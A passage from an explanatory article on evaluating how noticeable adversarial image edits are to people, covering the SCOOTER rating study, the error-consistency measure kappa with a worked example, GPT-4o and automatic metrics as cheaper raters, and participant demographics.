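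The ratings of untouched photographs also depended on what people saw alongside them. They averaged about 1.0 in the DiffAttack experiment but 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment, although both used photographs from the same set of 2,966. This difference of 0.4 is twice the margin meant to cover normal variation. Different people took part in each experiment, but Fazlija and colleagues suggest that AdvPP's subtler changes made participants suspicious of everything. Those participants also spent about 24 minutes on the study, compared with 18 or 19 for most of the others.

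SCOOTER also has no task in which participants name what they see. This matters for invariance because Fazlija and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires the picture to keep the label that most people would give it. ACA produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, and some may show a different object, in which case the network's new answer could be correct. Adding a naming task would settle this. Participants were also looking for edits, having just practised on obvious ones, so their ratings probably overstate how often people would notice the changes in everyday use.

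### Failing on the same images

Error consistency uses a naming task and asks whether a model and a person get the same images wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing networks with people. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If c is the share of images on which they agree, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies p and q, the measure is

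κ = (c − e) / (1 − e), where e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images and share 4 of their 20 errors. The table shows κ for different numbers of shared errors.

| Shared errors | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows, so only κ shows whether a network tends to get the same images wrong as people do. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains κ in terms of copying. In this example, the network would score a κ of 0.5 on average if it copied the person's result on half the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

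Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen ordinary ImageNet networks and a brain-inspired one, CORnet-S. The human participants had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds and chosen from 16 categories, so the researchers converted each network's 1,000 class probabilities into the same 16. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between people, which serves as the human noise ceiling here. It was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S. Between the two networks it was 0.711, so they made largely the same mistakes.

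The measure needs images that are neither too easy nor too hard. If two observers each make one error in 100, κ is 1 when they miss the same image and about 0 when they miss different ones, so the score depends on a single picture. κ also doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as agreeing. Klein and colleagues point out that earlier work reported κ without confidence intervals. When they added the intervals, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks were not significant.

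### Cost, repeatability and who takes part

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, to rate every picture would cost at most about $5. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but to only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. ACA and AdvPP also had the smallest gaps in human ratings, so GPT-4o was least reliable on the attacks for which a human check matters most, though newer models may do better.

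Eight standard automatic measures of image quality did worse. Together they ranked NCF best, although people found it the most conspicuous attack, and they ranked AdvPP and ACA last. Sample size may explain part of this. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger for small sets of images, and the attacks' success rates imply about 240 pictures for AdvPP but 2,700 for NCF. Fazlija and colleagues also tried 15 measures that compare each altered picture with its original, as perceptual distances do. Even the best, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings.

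Error consistency requires less human testing in the long run because its images don't depend on the model. Once people have classified a set, researchers can score any number of new networks against the same answers. Adversarial images differ for each network, so researchers need new viewers every time they want a human score on them, such as Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10.

Automatic scores are also easier to repeat exactly than human tests. Fazlija and colleagues make their human test easier to repeat by fixing the exclusion rules in advance and publishing their pictures, ratings and code. Because of those rules, however, the results describe only attentive, English-speaking people with normal colour vision. The participants' median age was 29, and South African citizens were overrepresented. Everyone in Veerabadran and colleagues' online experiments was in North America,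 and the researchers didn't record age or sex. How many edited pictures someone is used to seeing may affect whether a picture looks edited to them, probably more than it affects whether they see a cat in it. None of these studies compared viewers from different cultures on either question.
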